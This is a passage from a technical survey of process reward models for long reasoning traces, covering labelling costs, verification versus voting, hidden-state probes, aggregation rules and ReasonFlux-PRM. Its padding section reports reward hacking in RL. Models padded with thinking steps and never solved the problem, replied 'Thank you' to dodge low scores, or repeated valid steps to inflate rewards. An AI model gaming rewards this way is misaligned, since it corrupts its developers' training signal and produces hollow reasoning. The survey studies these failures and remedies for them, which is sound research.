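or 800 times the length of the trace. An ordinary solution of 700 tokens and ten steps needs only 28,000 tokens, 40 times its length.

The number of tokens needed grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more steps to start rollouts from and each rollout is longer. If each step is $s$ tokens long, then $K = T/s$ and the total is $NT^2/2s$. A 64,000-token trace with steps of the same size would need 102.4 million tokens, and an 86,100-token response cut into 30-token steps would need nearly a billion. Capping the number of steps makes the growth linear.

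Prefix caching cuts the total number of tokens processed here by only about 11%. Without it, the model would read about 3.2 million tokens of earlier text, assuming the eight rollouts from a step share one reading. Caching removes nearly all of that reading but none of the 25.6 million generated tokens.

To produce such labels, Yang and colleagues ran eight rollouts from each of roughly a million steps, which took about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours, or about 83 GPU-seconds per step. At that rate, a 200-step trace takes 4.6 GPU-hours and 10,000 such traces take about 46,000. The figure for very long traces would probably be higher, because the rollouts would be longer.

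The Monte Carlo labels were also worse than those from OpenAI's o1. When each PRM chose among 64 solutions, the one trained on Monte Carlo labels was right 76.0% of the time, and one trained on o1's labels for the same solutions was right 78.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe labelling with a language model as much more efficient, but don't say what it costs. A judge that reads the example trace once and writes 8,000 tokens processes 40,000 tokens instead of 25.6 million, so it could be a far larger model and still cost less.

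A program can also run rollouts from fewer steps. Xiong and colleagues mention a binary search for the faulty step, which tests the middle of the solution, then moves later if the rollouts succeed and earlier if they fail. For 200 steps, this takes about eight tests, or roughly a million generated tokens. But the search assumes that once rollouts fail from one step, they also fail from every later step, and a trace that corrects itself can break that assumption.

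Training on the finished labels takes far less compute than producing them. A training pass takes about three times as much compute as processing the text, because calculating the weight adjustments takes about twice as much as the processing. For the example trace, a training pass is equivalent to processing 96,000 tokens. If the rollout model and the PRM are the same size, producing the labels takes about 270 times as much compute as one training pass over them.

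The gap is smaller for a generative verifier trained by reinforcement learning, because it has to generate judgements during training. Xiong and colleagues' judge generated four judgements per step, each limited to 3,096 tokens. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took about five days on eight A100s, while labelling, with 16 rollouts per step, took about 14 days. The solutions were ordinary ones, averaging under 800 tokens.

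Developers who use rollouts directly as rewards have to run them throughout training. *ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that answers questions about videos. It ran four rollouts from each scored step and scored at most six steps, so each response needed up to 24 continuations. Without that cap, a 200-step trace would need 800. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 59.7%, compared with 57.6% with outcome-only rewards, but the outcome-only model didn't get the same amount of compute. The paper names the compute needed for rollouts as the method's main limitation.

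### More checking or more answers

Compute spent on checking answers could instead go towards sampling more of them and taking a majority vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal compute. They used the same model to write and check solutions, and measured the cost as

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where $S$ is the number of solutions, $V$ is the number of checks per solution, and $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to a solution. A majority vote has $V = 0$. With $\lambda = 2$ and 32 checks, one checked solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones. The formula counts only generated tokens, so it slightly favours checking.

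On 128 MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B with a fine-tuned verifier needed eight times as much compute to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B showed the same pattern on AIME 2025, needing four times the compute to match voting and 16 times to beat it by 2.5%. Verification was more useful on hard problems, nearly doubling Llama's success rate on AIME 2024, though it used 256 times the compute.

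Montgomery and colleagues added a discriminative verifier that uses little compute to the comparison. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave each one a single score. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 with 32 solutions per problem.

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.6% |
| Highest-scoring solution | 60.8% |
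| Vote weighted by score | 68.8% |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% |

Choosing the solution with the highest score was less accurate than taking a vote without the scores, because the more solutions there are, the more likely it is that a wrong one gets a high score by chance. Combining the scores with the vote avoided this problem and was slightly more accurate than the vote alone, for about 2% more compute.

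Generative checking took much more compute than scoring. Writing 32 solutions took $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, scoring them took $4.1 \times 10^{14}$, and checking each one once with a 32-billion-parameter verifier took $3.1 \times 10^{16}$. The difference in time was even larger, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time. On one H100 GPU, writing the solutions took 1,434 seconds, scoring them took 1.66 seconds, and checking each one twice with the generative verifier took 3,424 seconds.

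With $10^{16}$ FLOPs of total compute, combining scores with votes beat generative checking by 2.5 points. Generative checking with two checks per solution did better only above $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, about the compute needed to write 35 solutions, and by then extra solutions were adding little.

This is good evidence for scoring with little compute, but not for scoring thinking traces, because the small verifier read only the final responses and gave no step scores. Compute wasn't a strong reason to leave out the traces, since a model of that size could read everything with about 5% of the compute needed to write it. In a separate test, Montgomery and colleagues trained a verifier that also read the thinking traces, and accuracy fell with every selection method that used the scores.

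More recent evidence on checking individual steps is inconclusive. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of justified steps, has language models check each one, and then certifies the answer or declines to. Over three runs on 100 graduate-level science questions, the system certified 35% of its attempts. Of the certified answers, 87.6% were correct, compared with 56.3% of the solver's first answers.

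The system generated 44,761 tokens per question, enough for about eight ordinary attempts. When Gupta and colleagues took eight attempts and kept the 35 questions with the strongest agreement, 82.9% of the answers were correct. The 4.8-point difference has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be better. With 30 attempts, which used 57% more tokens in total than the step checker, voting answered 92.7% of 41 questions correctly.

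The system used some of its compute on work other than judging. In a diagnostic run with a weaker set-up, 52 of 88 completed questions ended before reaching a judge because the program couldn't build a valid chain of steps. Better software might fix much of this.

For choosing a final answer on a modest compute budget, the best default seems to be sampling more solutions and weighting the votes with a lightweight scorer. Compute-heavy checking makes more sense once extra samples stop improving the vote, or when the right answer is often in the minority. But a vote can't identify the bad step in a trace or give different steps different rewards, and it doesn't work well for proofs, which have no short answers to count. The case for step scoring is stronger for those uses, although none of these comparisons tested them.

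### Using what the generator has already computed

A PRM that reads the text repeats work, because the generator has already processed every token it wrote. A probe avoids this by using the generator's hidden states, the vectors the generator computes for each token. The probe is a small network that learns to predict from these vectors whether the reasoning will succeed.

In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a probe with about 2 million parameters, using only whether final answers were correct as labels. The probe takes one vector from the end of each step and gives the whole solution a single score. Scoring a solution this way takes about 100,000 times less compute than with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. When choosing among eight solutions, the probe nearly matched that PRM on GSM8K, but the PRM was better on harder problems, especially those from AIME.

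Li and Zhu also tested the probe on Qwen3-4B, a model that writes thinking traces. Given one correct and one incorrect solution to the same MATH problem, the probe scored the correct one higher about 88% of the time when it read only the final response, but 67% when it also read the trace. They think that hidden states during a trace often reflect a temporary mistake or doubt. Including the trace had little effect on selection accuracy, which was 87.0% without it and 86.3% with it.

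Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, got useful scores from the traces themselves. Their system, STEP, uses a two-layer network to score the hidden state at every blank line. They trained the network on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces, labelling every step in a trace as correct or incorrect to match the trace as a whole. They weighted the votes of 64 traces per problem by each trace's average score, and compared the results with an unweighted vote and a vote weighted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

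| Model and problems | Unweighted | PRM | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 71.7% | 75.8% |

STEP was best each time, but each set has only 30 problems and the figures average four runs, so its largest lead over the PRM is about five answers in 120. The PRM was also at a disadvantage because these traces averaged well over 20,000 tokens, far more than its context window holds. Since STEP's labels come from outcomes, a low score doesn't mean that the current step is wrong.

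An uncertainty head is a similar small network that estimates how likely a step is to be wrong. *ReProbe* (2025) uses small networks that read internal features at every token and combine them into a score for each step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* reports that one such network has 19 million parameters, less than 0.3% as many as a 7-billion-parameter PRM.

Token probabilities offer an even simpler signal. A basic confidence score for $n$ tokens is the average log probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote:

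$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Scoring traces by token confidence needs no training and almost no extra compute, but incorrect traces can also have high confidence. Liang and colleagues found that STEP ranked correct traces above incorrect ones more reliably than token confidence did, even when both used only the early part of each trace.

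Probes and uncertainty heads need access to the generator's internal activations, so in practice only its developer, or someone running an open model, can use them. Confidence scores need token probabilities, which a company may not provide for its model's thinking, while a text-reading scorer needs only the trace itself. One could also run an open model over another model's trace and probe the open model's hidden states, but this takes a full pass over the text, which loses most of the compute savings.

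### Stopping early and checking selectively

When scoring takes little compute, it can also save compute overall by letting a program stop weak traces early. If the program samples many traces and stops half of them a quarter of the way through, it generates 37.5% fewer tokens. But it may also stop traces that would have recovered.

Every unfinished trace keeps its stored results in GPU memory. When that memory is full, an ordinary server pauses some traces until others finish, while STEP stops the lowest-scoring trace. Liang and colleagues compared STEP with DeepConf, a method that finishes 16 traces, uses them to set a confidence threshold, and stops any of the other 48 that fall below it. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on the HMMT problems from 2024 and 2025.

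| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 64 | 62.9% | 2.01 million | 2,891 s |
| DeepConf | 64.2% | 1.04 million | 1,666 s |
| STEP | 66.3% | 1.10 million | 1,061 s |

STEP used slightly more tokens than DeepConf but took much less time because no trace had to wait. It wasn't always more accurate. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, DeepConf reached 90.0% and STEP 88.3%, both above the majority vote's 86.7%. Early stopping evidently didn't remove enough good traces to lower the vote's accuracy. A system that follows only one trace has no others to rely on if it stops a good one.

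A program can also reject a single step and generate it again. Xiong and colleagues had their 7-billion-parameter judge check each step as the model wrote it, with up to five attempts per step. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 73.3% to 79.0%, and the model discarded an average of only 295 tokens per solution. That figure leaves out the text the judge wrote, which could easily be longer than the solution, so the method may be no more accurate than a vote that uses the same compute.

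To save compute, a program can use a lightweight scorer to decide what a more demanding one should check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) ranks solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, counting 1 unit to sample and score each solution and 10 units to verify it. Sampling 64 solutions and verifying the best five therefore takes 114 units, compared with 704 for verifying them all. These unit values are assumptions, since verification in the maths experiment only compared final answers.

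*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) applies a similar idea to partial solutions. Filtering and ranking them before verification reduced verifier calls per problem from 64 to 54, while accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 45.0% to 51.8%. Accuracy may have risen because the filter removed partial solutions that the verifier would have overrated.

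For the 200-step trace, sending only a tenth of the steps to a generative verifier would cut its output from 100,000 tokens to 10,000. But the verifier can't catch errors in steps that the low-compute scorer doesn't send it. On DeltaBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B missed about 70% of the wrong sections at its main threshold, so even a perfect verifier would have missed them too. A looser threshold would send the verifier more of the errors, along with many correct sections. Clearing those would only take more compute.

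## Turning hundreds of step scores into one: aggregation and trajectory-aware reward models

Choosing between thinking traces, or rewarding a whole trace in training, requires combining the step scores into one number, which is called aggregation. An aggregation rule that works on ten steps can fail on several hundred, and traces are often that long. *TrajSelector* (2025), a system for choosing among traces, couldn't use the older language model BERT as its scorer because the number of steps often exceeded BERT's limit of 512 tokens.

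### What length does to each rule

Suppose a PRM gives every good step 0.95 and a fatal mistake 0.1. The table shows the overall scores that four common aggregation rules would give a short flawed solution, a long flawed trace and a long flawless one.

| Rule | 10 good steps, one fatal | 200 good steps, one fatal | 200 good steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.873 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
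| Product | 0.060 | 0.0000035 | 0.000035 |
| Sum | 9.6 | 190.1 | 190.0 |

The fatal step lowers the long trace's mean by only 0.004, so a flawless trace whose steps averaged 0.94 would score below the flawed one. The sum is worse, because the flawed trace's extra step is enough to place it above the flawless one.

The product ranks the flawed short solution far above the flawless long trace, because 200 scores slightly below 1 multiply to almost zero. Taking the 201st root of the flawed trace's product corrects for length, but the result, 0.939, hides the mistake almost as much as the mean does.

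The minimum catches the mistake at any length, but a single false alarm is enough to sink a good trace. At the 1% false-alarm rate used earlier, with independent errors, the chance that a PRM flags a flawless 300-step trace is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

To bring that down to 5%, the PRM could make only one false alarm in about 5,800 steps. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in confusing passages, so fewer traces would contain one. But taking the minimum also has the problem with repaired mistakes described earlier.

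Some programs use only the last step's score. That suits a PRM that estimates value, but it discards all the earlier scores. Gan and colleagues' running estimate of validity discards less, because the final estimate also depends on the earlier steps.

Voting can reduce the effect of false alarms when solutions are scored by their minimum step score. *SCAN* (2025) compared picking the solution with the highest minimum against a vote weighted by each solution's minimum, and the vote chose better answers. This makes sense because a false alarm lowers only the flagged solution's weight, and other solutions with the same answer can still give it enough weight to win.

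A weighted average that favours the worst steps lies between the mean and the minimum. The weakest-link PRM of Jia and colleagues uses one, but its behaviour changes with length. If one bad step scores $\Delta$ lower than each of $n$ good steps, its share of the total weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}}$$

With $\Delta = 0.85$ and $\tau = 1$, the bad step gets 19% of the weight among 10 good steps but only 1.2% among 200, so the rule is practically a mean. With $\tau = 0.1$, the bad step gets 96% among 200 good steps and 63% among 2,900. A developer who sets $\tau$ on short solutions would therefore need to lower it for long traces. Consistent with this, Jia and colleagues prove that minimising their training loss recovers the right step labels, but only if $\tau$ is small enough, and the proof assumes a maximum number of steps.

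Making $\tau$ very small causes a different problem in training. When Jia and colleagues used only the most suspicious point of each solution, their PRM soon turned into an outcome model, making useful predictions only at the end and giving a trivial value everywhere else. The text up to the last step contains the whole solution, so the PRM could fit the outcome labels from that point alone.

### How padding raises the reward

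*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on data-analysis agents, still describes the sum and the mean as the typical rules for combining step scores. Both are riskier in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N, because the model can change the number and kind of steps it writes.

With a sum, any extra step that scores above zero raises the reward. With a mean, the extra steps have to score above the current average. If a trace has $n$ steps with mean $m$, and the model adds $k$ filler steps that each score $f$, the new mean is

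$$m' = \frac{nm + kf}{n + k}$$

Filler can easily score well because restating the problem or repeating a correct equation introduces no errors. If a 100-step trace has a mean step score of 0.80, adding 100 restatements that each score 0.98 raises the mean to 0.89.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that a model can exploit a sum very quickly. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by the total reward from that step onwards:

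$$Q_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The more steps there are, the larger this total can get. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems, with rewards from a PRM that they had trained on PRM800K. The PRM gave general thinking steps higher scores than attempts at a solution, so the model learned to write thinking steps and never solve the problem. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

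Their alternative replaces the total with a minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest reward of the $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

In practice, multiplying each reward by a weight that favours the lowest ones, with a temperature of 0.1, approximates taking the minimum. The model then gains nothing by padding its reasoning, since adding steps can't raise the minimum. With PRM rewards alone, the model reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from outcome rewards.

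But the minimum has the opposite weakness, because a model can avoid low scores by writing less. After 270 training steps, the model started to answer with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so it could not take into account that no solution would follow, and it gave these replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by adding an answer check for a tenth of the problems, which also raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Nearly all of that rise came from one benchmark, AMC23. The average on the other four rose from about 45.4% to 46%.

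A PRM can score repetitive responses too highly even when their final answers are right. In another run, with doubled process rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five steps. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found a similar problem when it used the Math-Shepherd PRM to rank nine models. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked first by PRM score but eighth by a rubric for reasoning quality. The PRM had given its repetitive continuations high scores because each repeated step was valid on its own.

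Extra steps aren't always padding, though. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained only on process rewards deviated from the reference number of steps by 6.49, compared with 3.64 for one trained on outcome rewards. The process-trained model also had the highest accuracy of the versions tested, so some of the extra text may have helped.

One remedy is to reward the change in value from one step to the next. If $V_t$ is the value after step $t$, the rewards add up to

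$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_T - V_0$$

so a step that changes nothing earns nothing. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) uses such differences because step rewards that are never negative can't penalise useless steps. Most differences turned out to be zero, which left little to learn from, so the method also gives a step a discounted share of the next significant change. Li and colleagues use the same stricter rule as *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards*, which counts only gains beyond the best point so far. A model then can't earn credit repeatedly by losing the thread and finding it again.

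Averaging values instead of adding up their changes brings the padding problem back. Wu and colleagues average the success rates of the rollouts from each step. Suppose the success rates after three steps are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their mean is 0.58, but three needless checks after the problem is solved would raise it to 0.79. Wu and colleagues limit this effect by scoring at most six steps and capping their bonus for the number of steps. Another approach is to correct the PRM itself, as in CoLD, which the survey by Zheng and colleagues lists as a method that uses counterfactual comparisons to reduce length bias in PRM scores.

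### The pilot study behind ReasonFlux-PRM

A better aggregation rule can't fix poor step scores or measure the quality of a trace's overall plan. ReasonFlux-PRM, the best-known trajectory-aware PRM, adds a separate score for the whole trace. Zou and colleagues built it after a pilot study of existing PRMs.

They first used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini Flash Thinking on 1,000 problems, splitting the traces at blank lines and averaging the step scores. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily, although R1's tended to be higher. When the PRM scored only the final responses, it separated the two models more clearly.

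This is weaker evidence against the PRM than it seems. Nobody had established which model wrote the better traces, so the overlap may not have been a mistake. Averaging may also have caused part of the overlap, because a few bad steps can lower a short response's mean score a lot but barely change a long trace's.

The second part of the pilot was the data-selection test described earlier, in which PRMs chose training examples for a 14-billion-parameter student model. Zou and colleagues tested the students on the 500 MATH problems, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on a human-curated set gave an average accuracy of 46.7% over the four tests. Training on the 72-billion-parameter PRM's choices gave 44.1%, and training on the three smaller PRMs' choices gave between 30.3% and 39.8%. Two of the smaller PRMs did slightly worse than random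 selection, which gave 35.0%.

### How ReasonFlux-PRM scores a trace

Zou and colleagues write the trace as steps $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and the final response as steps $a_1, \ldots, a_T$. They give each trace step three scores, which become the PRM's training targets.

The alignment score measures how similar the trace step is to the response step with the same number. An encoder $\Phi$ turns each step into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

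$$r_t^{\text{align}} = \text{sim}\big(\Phi(s_t), \Phi(a_t)\big)$$

The quality score $r_t^{\text{qual}}$ comes from GPT-4o, which judges whether the step is sound and makes progress, given the problem, the earlier steps and the final response.

The coherence score compares the step with the one before it, relative to a set $\mathcal{N}$ of steps from unrelated traces:

$$r_t^{\text{coh}} = \log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s_t))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{s' \in \mathcal{N}} \exp\big(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s'))/\tau\big)}$$

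It is high when a step continues the previous one and low when the subject changes abruptly. A weighted average then combines the three scores:

$$r_t^{\text{step}} = \sum_k \frac{e^{r_t^k}}{\sum_j e^{r_t^j}}\; r_t^k, \qquad j, k \in \{\text{align}, \text{qual}, \text{coh}\}$$

These weights favour the highest score, the reverse of what Cheng and colleagues and Jia and colleagues do across steps. Suppose a false step has an alignment of 0.9, a coherence of 0.8 and a quality of 0.1. The quality score gets 19% of the weight, so the step's target is 0.71, compared with 0.60 for a plain average. The coherence score is also a logarithm with no fixed upper limit, so without rescaling it could outweigh the other two.

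The reward for the whole trace tests its strategy. GPT-4o reads the trace and the response and summarises the approach as a template. For the rectangle problem, this might be "write equations for the perimeter and area, form a quadratic, solve it and take the larger root". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then tries to solve the problem $N = 5$ times by following the template, and the reward is the share of correct attempts:

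$$r^{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[y^{(j)} \text{ is correct}\big]$$

A trace with a sound plan and an arithmetic slip can therefore score well, as intended. But the reward also depends on the smaller model. A clever strategy that that model can't carry out scores badly, while a template that includes intermediate results could score well even if the strategy is poor.

The PRM learns both kinds of reward from one loss, where $R_\phi$ is its prediction and $y$ is the trace followed by the response:

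$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{step}}}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_\phi(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}, a) - r_t^{\text{step}}\big)^2 + \lambda_{\text{final}}\big(R_\phi(x, y) - r^{\text{final}}\big)^2$$

Dividing by $T$ stops long traces from dominating the training, but it also makes one misjudged step count for less as the trace gets longer.

To select data or choose among N answers, a program adds the mean predicted step score to the predicted score for the whole:

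$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{r}_t^{\text{step}} + \alpha\,\hat{r}^{\text{final}}$$

In GRPO, this is mixed with the outcome reward:

$$r^{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,r^{\text{out}} + \beta\,\hat{r}$$

Each response still has a single reward, so all its tokens share one advantage, as they do with outcome rewards. The step scores help rank whole responses, but using them this way loses much of their appeal for long traces.

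### Results

The table shows the student model's accuracy after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from each source.

| Selected by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 84.8 | 47.5 | 51.4 |
| Humans | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, responses only | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 | 44.1 |
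| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 | 39.8 |
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 | 34.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 | 30.3 |

ReasonFlux-PRM's selection beat the human selection by 4.7 points on average and the much larger Qwen PRM's by 7.3. The abstract by Zou and colleagues reports an average gain of 12.1% from fine-tuning but doesn't name a baseline. The figure probably refers to the gain over the average of all seven alternatives, which is about 12 points. That comparison favors ReasonFlux-PRM, because the seven include random choice and two PRMs that did worse than random.

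The AIME results add little evidence. The lead over the human set is two problems out of 30 on the 2024 test, and there is no lead on the 15-problem version of the 2025 test used here. The MATH result is more convincing, with a lead of 30 problems out of 500. On GPQA, the lead is 12 questions out of 198.

It is also unclear whether all the PRMs chose from the same pool of traces. According to one appendix, the older PRMs ranked 59,000 traces from Gemini. According to another, ReasonFlux-PRM ranked the OpenThoughts collection, whose traces come from R1. Elsewhere, Zou and colleagues say that ReasonFlux-PRM also selected from the 59,000 Gemini traces. If the pools did differ, some of the improvement could come from better source traces instead of better selection.

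For reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO and averaged each result over 16 runs. These are the averages over the same four tests.

| Model trained | Outcome reward only | With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 58.5 | 61.3 |

The gains are 3.8 and 5.0 points over outcome rewards, close to the 4.5% in the abstract, and about 3 points over the other PRM. The two uses also work well together. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 84.8% on MATH after fine-tuning on data selected by ReasonFlux-PRM and then training with outcome rewards. Adding ReasonFlux-PRM's scores to the reward raised this to 89.8%.

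In best-of-N selection with up to 16 candidates, ReasonFlux-PRM beat majority voting, Skywork's PRM and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on all four tests. The abstract gives an average gain of 6.3%, but again there is no named baseline.

Zou and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the weight on the whole-trace score, when selecting data.

| Test | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
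|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| MATH | 81.2 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.2 |

No single value of $\alpha$ matches the main result of 40.0, 33.3 and 84.8, which seems to combine the best figures from two settings. The difference is only two AIME problems or 1.2 points on MATH. The poor results at 0.1 suggest that the whole-trace score accounts for much of the performance.

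This is probably even more true of long traces. One fatal step among 201 lowers the mean step score by 0.004. If the same mistake lowers the whole-trace score from 0.9 to 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 1, it lowers $\hat{r}$ by another 0.7, over 150 times as much.

Increasing $\beta$, the weight on the PRM in GRPO, from 0.1 to 0.8 raised MATH accuracy from 73.6% to 76.8%. PRM size also mattered, as using a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM gave 73.8%, hardly better than outcome rewards alone.

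### Problems with the design

The alignment score assumes that the trace and the response have the same number of steps and present the same content in the same order. A long trace violates both assumptions. If a trace has 1,700 steps and its response has 12, the twelfth trace step, where the model may still be defining its variables, is paired with the final answer, and the last 1,688 steps are not paired with anything. Matching each trace step with the most similar response step would fix the mismatched numbering, but a useful idea that the response leaves out would still score badly. In the Fourier example, the observation that the signal is an odd function does not appear in the printed lines of the response.

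A step can also be on topic without being correct. In the rectangle passage, the false equation "a + b = 20" would look very much like a response step that states "a + b = 10". The line that catches the mistake, "Wait, the perimeter counts each side twice", would look less like it, so alignment could reward the error more than the correction. Coherence could similarly penalize a return to an old assumption after a long detour, because the return changes the subject. The quality score is supposed to correct for this, but the weighting gives it the least influence when it is the lowest of the three scores.

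*R2-Write* (2026) links the trace to the response more directly. It trains a model for open-ended writing, and its reward depends on whether each reflection in the trace identifies a real problem and whether the final text makes the proposed revision. Traces became 20% shorter than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the gains in writing quality remained. A version for mathematics could check whether the response still uses a claim withdrawn in the trace.

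ReasonFlux-PRM also scores each trace step with the final response as part of its input. This works for selecting data, best-of-N, and computing rewards after a response is complete, but it can't guide a search or stop a weak trace early, because the response doesn't exist yet. If the response is wrong, the alignment score rewards the steps that led to the wrong answer.

Zou and colleagues give one example of ReasonFlux-PRM finding an error. The problem is to maximise $1/b^2 - a^2$ for $a$ between −6 and −2 and $b$ between 3 and 5, but the solution minimises $-a^2$ instead of maximising it. The step scores are 0.98, 1.00, 0.50, 0.90, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.28, falling to 0.30 at the mistake, and the whole-trace score is 0.20. This is good error detection in a trace of seven scored steps. Adding 200 routine steps scored at 0.95, however, would raise the mean step score from 0.60 to 0.94. The paper's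 other tests measured the accuracy of trained models or selected answers, not agreement with human step labels like those in DeltaBench.

### Scoring only the whole trace

If most of the benefit comes from the whole-trace score, a developer could drop the step scores. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) does this for open-ended requests, where the quality of a step depends on what the user wants and is hard to define. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does it for maths and science. Its thinking reward model (TRM), the main successor to ReasonFlux-PRM, gives each trace a single score, so no aggregation is needed.

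The training labels come from comparing two traces for the same problem. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first turns each trace into a graph by choosing which earlier steps each new step builds on. To keep the prompt short, it chooses only from the current line of reasoning and the ends of other branches. It then compares summaries of the two graphs for overall organisation, and compares the steps on the main path to each answer for soundness and economy. Zhang and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, three times each, and kept only consistent preferences. This produced 103,000 training pairs. If $R(s)$ is the TRM's score and $s^+$ is the preferred trace, training minimises

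$$-\log \sigma\big(R(s^+) - R(s^-)\big)$$

All the traces in these pairs had correct final answers, so the TRM learned about reasoning quality separately from answer correctness. Human experts agreed with 90% of the sampled labels, excluding ties.

On about 1,500 held-out pairs, the TRM scored the better-labelled trace higher 88.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for ReasonFlux-PRM and 46.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The test favours the TRM because the same procedure labelled both the test pairs and its training data. The test also leaves out traces with wrong answers, which should be easier for the other two PRMs to score low. Still, ReasonFlux-PRM's scores match an independent standard of good reasoning more often than chance.

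In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues use the score $r_t$ only when the answer is right. With $r_v = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = r_v\,\big(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(r_t)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

Correct responses receive a reward between 0.8 and 1, and wrong ones receive 0, however good their traces look. Zou and colleagues' formula can reward a wrong response more than a correct one. With $\beta = 0.8$, a wrong response with $\hat{r} = 1.4$ receives 1.12, while a correct one with $\hat{r} = 1$ receives 1.

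Zhang and colleagues also claim to prove that their reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, but this claim is too strong. A model that is always right but has a trace score $\sigma(r_t)$ of 0.1 gets an average reward of 0.82, while one that is right 95% of the time with a trace score of 0.9 gets 0.93. Training could therefore raise trace scores while making the model slightly less accurate.

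They trained three models with outcome rewards alone, with ReasonFlux-PRM in this formula, and with the TRM. Each figure averages five benchmarks.

| Model trained | Benchmarks | Outcome only | ReasonFlux-PRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science and general | 17.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Maths | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Science and general | 27.9 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
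| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Science and general | 27.9 | 29.8 | 31.8 |
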